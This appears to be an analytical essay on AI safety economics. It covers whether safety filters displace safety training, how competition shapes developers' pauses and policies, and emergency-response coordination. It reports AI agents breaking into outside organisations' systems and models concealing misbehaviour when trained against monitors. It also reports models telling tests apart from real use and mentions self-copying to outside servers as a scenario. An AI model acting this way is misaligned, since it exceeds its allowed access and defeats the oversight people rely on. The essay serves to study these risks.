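The missing experiment would compare two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, testing each with and without the same classifier. It should include a probe, which may work better or worse on a model that never learned the filtered subject.

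For harmful conduct by AI agents, whether training makes monitoring more or less valuable depends on the kind of training. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most of the cheating, because signs of it still tend to appear in the agents' written reasoning. Training that keeps this reasoning clear would complement monitoring by making it more valuable. Training a model against a monitor can have the opposite effect. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites research in which such training encouraged a model to conceal misbehaviour. To tell which effect each kind of training has, developers would need to measure how much a monitor catches before and after it.

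The rates of catastrophic failures are the most important to know and the hardest to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a million uses, a developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use. The 198,000 attempts on the newest classifier are far too few to show this.

Anthropic's filters have become cheaper, which offers an unusually good chance to test whether a cheaper remedy displaces prevention in practice. The test would require figures for the company's spending on upstream prevention before and after the cost fell.

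## How AI developers have behaved under competition

No integrated developer exists to compare with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors, so a direct test is impossible. The evidence here mostly concerns horizontal integration.

A weaker test would follow one company's spending on upstream prevention as it gained rivals or its filters became cheaper. No major developer appears to publish separate spending figures for prevention and remedies. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that "evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management practices remains limited". Companies report too few incidents for outsiders to judge how well the measures work or how consistently companies apply them. The first edition, in 2025, warned that competitive pressure may lead companies to neglect risk management, but the warning was about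 incentives rather than a measured effect.

Published policies fill only part of this gap. Twelve companies issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most of the commitments are voluntary. Bengio and colleagues find no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), it lists three main costs: running the Claude models for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety training presumably falls under research and development, and filters under the cost of running the models, but neither category separates safety from other work.

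In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use. A filter that adds 1 percent to running costs would cost about $24 million if it covered all the paid traffic. Anthropic's 2025 design, which added 23.7 percent, would have cost about $560 million for the same traffic. The difference would buy about 9 percent more computing for training and research. Outsiders cannot tell whether such a saving went into safer training, more capable models or something else.

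Computing is only part of the cost of a remedy. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them. If the share was the same in the first half of the year, they brought in $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion in those six months, more than 30 times the computing cost of the 1 percent filter. Monitoring that led to faster bans could therefore cost far more in lost sales than in computing.

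That figure overstates the loss, because Anthropic also reports more demand than its computers can serve, so another customer could use the freed capacity. Some of the rule-breakers may have broken only commercial terms, without endangering anyone. Competition matters more for how well a ban works, because a banned customer can move to a rival, whereas a horizontally integrated developer could exclude the customer from all its models.

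Vertical separation can weaken the same remedy. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic, which sells partly through cloud companies, warns that its checks on customers' identities vary by sales channel. A firm that owned its sales channels could apply the same checks in all of them.

Lack of money does not seem to limit Anthropic's prevention. In Rose's study of airlines, less profitable carriers had more accidents, but Anthropic keeps about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers. It made a small operating loss in the first half of the year because it spent so much on research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), puts the company's funds on hand at $131 billion.

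AI developers have little time to spare. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and that no company has kept the lead for long. If a model sells well for only six months before rivals overtake it, a month's delay could cost a sixth of its best sales. In the theoretical model of Choi and colleagues, firms race for a lasting share of the market. AI developers may have to hurry even if they can't win a lasting share, because a company that skips a release loses sales at once.

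CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic concedes in its IPO prospectus that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. A prospectus is weak evidence of how a company behaves, because companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Policies that make allowance for rivals

The clearest signs that competition lowers safety standards are in the companies' own policies. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It ended that pledge in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

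OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a similar provision at Anthropic as a relaxation of commitments. That provision allowed weaker safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without them.

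Developers that will pause only when they have a lead won't pause when the race is closest. Suppose two developers each need a month to fix a problem, and each will stop only if it is more than a month ahead. A developer with a three-month lead stops. If the two are level, neither stops, even if both would prefer that both did. A single integrated developer would have no rival, so its decision to pause wouldn't depend on having a lead.

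Some companies also judge a new model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to that from existing models. Suppose that one in 1,000 attempts at some serious attack succeeds today. The first unsafe model would raise that to 11 in 1,000, and a second, equally capable one would raise it only to 12, since most attackers could already use the first. A developer that accepts an increase of up to 2 in 1,000 would not release the first model but would release the second. One careless developer can therefore lead others to loosen their safeguards without changing their stated tolerance for risk.

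Such a rule has some logic, because if the danger already exists, a company that holds back loses sales and protects few people. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns investors that its precautions may let less cautious rivals improve their models faster. But these policies govern when a company will pause and which safeguards it requires, and they don't show how much safety training it does. They affect upstream prevention indirectly, because a company that doesn't pause loses time it could have used for prevention.

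### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI and Anthropic acted more cautiously in the summer of 2026 than these policies would suggest. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI had further trouble in September. The two companies responded as follows.

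| Response | What it added |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks (announced in August) | Delay |
| Anthropic suspended certain cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises | Delay |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days in September | Delay and remedies: tighter network limits, software patches, better monitoring and shutdown systems |
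| OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Delay, and upstream work if OpenAI retrains the model before release |
| Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise | None directly, though the evaluators could press for any of the three |

OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause. Before resuming, it used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted environments and fixed the weaknesses they found (Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). These measures all secure the environment around the models and don't change their tendencies, so they are remedial safeguards even though the models were not yet on sale.

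METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to better protect its weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) cites the prospectus for this. Protection against theft is also a measure around the model, but the delay was substantial in a market where models become outdated so quickly.

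OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example of prevention. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI did so over safety concerns, after the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests. This will be upstream prevention if customers wait while OpenAI retrains the model until it reliably stays within those limits, but releasing the same model under stricter controls would substitute a remedy for prevention.

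Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new AI models with additional safeguards after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is unclear whether, without those safeguards, the companies would have removed the dangerous knowledge, delayed the models or released them anyway. The episode is therefore consistent with safeguards displacing prevention, but does not prove it.

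The pauses are evidence against the simplest race models, in which a developer with a close rival never stops. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may show such restraint when the danger to themselves is high. But the pauses were short, and the companies lost little from them compared with their growth. Eleven days is about 6 percent of a six-month sales life, and the loss would be smaller if the pause in training delayed the release by less than eleven days. Anthropic released new models in September.

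The companies were responding to regulators as well as the market. In October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, formally demanded information from Anthropic on matters including the safety and security of its products. An integrated developer would have faced the same regulators and might have stopped for longer, since no rival would have gained from the delay.

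Anthropic's pledge to admit outside evaluators shows the kind of restraint a developer will offer without waiting for its rivals. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding such evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as confirmation that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond this. A developer that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and a little time, while one that slows down for long could lose customers. Evaluators could make coordination easier if they told rivals or governments whether a company was keeping its word, but not if their findings stayed inside the company.

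Anthropic's ownership makes its conduct harder to interpret. Its seven founders still hold 50.1 percent of the votes after the sale of shares, and its directors must weigh a public-benefit purpose alongside shareholders' interests. A costly delay at Anthropic may therefore reflect its founders' wishes more than the incentives competition creates. The shares began trading only in November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether new shareholders will change its behaviour.

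### Has rivalry improved alignment?

Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new models has made them safer. To release models frequently, a company needs a fast way to find out whether a new model misbehaves, so it has a strong incentive to build better tests. Rinehart's main example is Petri, an AI agent that puts another model through realistic conversations and tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery. A separate model scores the result.

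Developers can use a misalignment score for upstream prevention by changing how they train a model, measuring the effect and trying again before release. Rinehart reports that misalignment as measured by Petri fell substantially over 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the models became more capable. If competition simply drove developers to neglect safety training, the scores should have stagnated or worsened.

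The trend shows that prevention can improve under competition, but not that competition caused the improvement, because there are no scores from a single integrated developer to compare. A monopolist selling AI agents to businesses would also want to keep them from deceiving its customers, who would pay less for an untrustworthy product. A developer with rivals could also win customers from less reliable competitors, and Amodei has argued that companies can compete on safety. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that it may have to withdraw or retrain a deployed model "at significant expense". That expense gives any developer a reason to find failures early, with or without rivals.

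Rinehart says that xAI, which competes with the other three developers, has behaved very differently from them. If companies under similar pressure can behave so differently, something besides competition must matter a good deal, such as what their leaders and customers want.

The scores may also exaggerate the progress. Bengio and colleagues note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer that trains towards a score will also do best on what the test covers. Suppose training cuts the rate of misbehaviour from 10 to 2 percent in situations like the test's and leaves it at 10 percent elsewhere. If half of real use resembles the test, the rate in real use falls only to 6 percent.

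Rinehart wrote in April 2026, before the summer's incidents, which involved two of the three companies with improving scores. Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misconfigured testing environment and found no sign that its models had deliberately evaded oversight, so those incidents do not directly contradict the trend. But a falling average is weak evidence about rare, serious failures, and more capable agents can do more damage when they fail.

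Rinehart also draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who preferred building the capacity to absorb harm to anticipating it, because each correction adds to the knowledge available for the next. This argument supports remedies more than prevention, and it works best where society survives its mistakes and can correct them. Rinehart accepts that nothing guarantees that alignment will keep up with much more capable models.

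### Does outside work displace the companies' own?

Charities and governments also pay for AI safety research. One argument, which has become stronger since the Hugging Face incident, is that much of this money has little effect. A company invests in safety until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in failures, lost customers and fines. If outsiders supply work that the company would have paid for, it can cut its own spending and end up no safer than it would have been anyway.

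The company would then behave like the deployers in Tsoy's model, which add only the safety work the provider has left undone. Outsiders can still increase total safety work by doing what companies would not fund, such as research on how countries could verify a treaty, or by changing how much safety work is profitable, for instance through liability laws.

Visible incidents alarm companies, governments and the public, who then demand more safety. A safeguard that prevents small incidents also prevents some of that alarm, so later spending on safety may be lower than it would have been. On this view, a good remedy can displace prevention by hiding the evidence that a model needs better training, an effect that the economic models leave out.

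Events in 2026 fit part of this explanation. After failures became public, developers paused and then strengthened their controls. OpenAI also began a broad review of its models' activity, which led it to notify more than 100 organisations. These responses show that incidents can raise developers' effort, but they don't show that outside research lowers it. Researchers can't test for displacement without separate accounts, because they would need to find cases where outside funding rose for reasons unrelated to a company's needs and then check whether the company's own spending fell.

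There is also some contrary evidence. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI, which gave the company more to fix. Anthropic's delay to guard against theft does not appear to have followed any publicly known theft of its models. OpenAI's own agents found flaws in a planned exercise, so companies can learn what needs fixing before outsiders are harmed.

Displacement also depends on whether outsiders supply finished safety work or make such work cheaper. In Tsoy's model, lowering deployers' training costs raised total safety. Better research tools, including automated alignment research, could have a similar effect on developers. Public funding for those tools may therefore increase prevention even at companies that care only about profit.

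A horizontal merger would not remove the problem. The merged developer might choose a higher level of safety than the competing developers had, but it would also do less safety work itself when outsiders did some of it.

### Do companies neglect response?

Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when it fails, which is the opposite of the worry that prevention is displaced. The policies set out tests for dangerous capabilities, conditions for release and limits on use, but contain little about how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would act together in an emergency.

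The argument holds even if prevention is good. If safeguards stop 99 percent of dangerous events, the chance that at least one of 100 independent events gets through is about 63 percent. Someone then has to decide whom to warn, which systems to shut down and when it is safe to restart them. Every company benefits if others are prepared, but each pays for its own staff, drills and spare capacity, so each has an incentive to leave the expense to others.

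Uncertainty makes cooperation on prevention harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which a group must jointly contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When participants do not know how much is enough, contributions collapse, even though they would prefer to cooperate. Each expects the others to give too little, so contributing seems wasted. AI developers face similar uncertainty because they disagree about how much risk is too much and cannot see how their rivals would respond to a warning.

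Mengesha uses "prevention" to cover more than upstream prevention. It includes limits on use and conditions for release, which leave the model's tendencies unchanged, and the filters needed to meet those conditions are remedial safeguards. A policy can therefore include many preventive measures in Mengesha's sense without requiring any safety training. Mengesha also maintains that further investment in prevention is worthwhile, so the argument does not support shifting money from training to filters.

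The events of 2026 support the complaint about coordination. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to suspend and for how long, and OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to resume. The events give less support to the idea that companies neglect response altogether. After the incidents, the two companies mostly announced response measures: pauses, patches, tighter monitoring and warnings to affected organisations. They improvised the measures that their written policies had left out.

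Mengesha's description of those policies is also partly out of date. Mengesha says they include firm commitments to halt or withhold deployment when safeguards are missing, but Anthropic's revised policy makes a pause depend on its lead over competitors. As commitments to stop weaken, plans for handling failure become more valuable, but so does prevention that does not rely on a company's willingness to stop.

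The proposed solution is a public registry of emergency plans. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to scenarios such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and what would trigger each response. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act when the trigger came.

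Such a registry could also help with pauses that no developer wants to make alone. If two evenly matched rivals had each filed a binding plan to stop for a month after the same kind of incident, neither would have to fear that the other would pull ahead during the pause. A horizontally integrated developer could order a pause without a registry, but it would still depend on cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments to contain a failure that had spread beyond its own systems.
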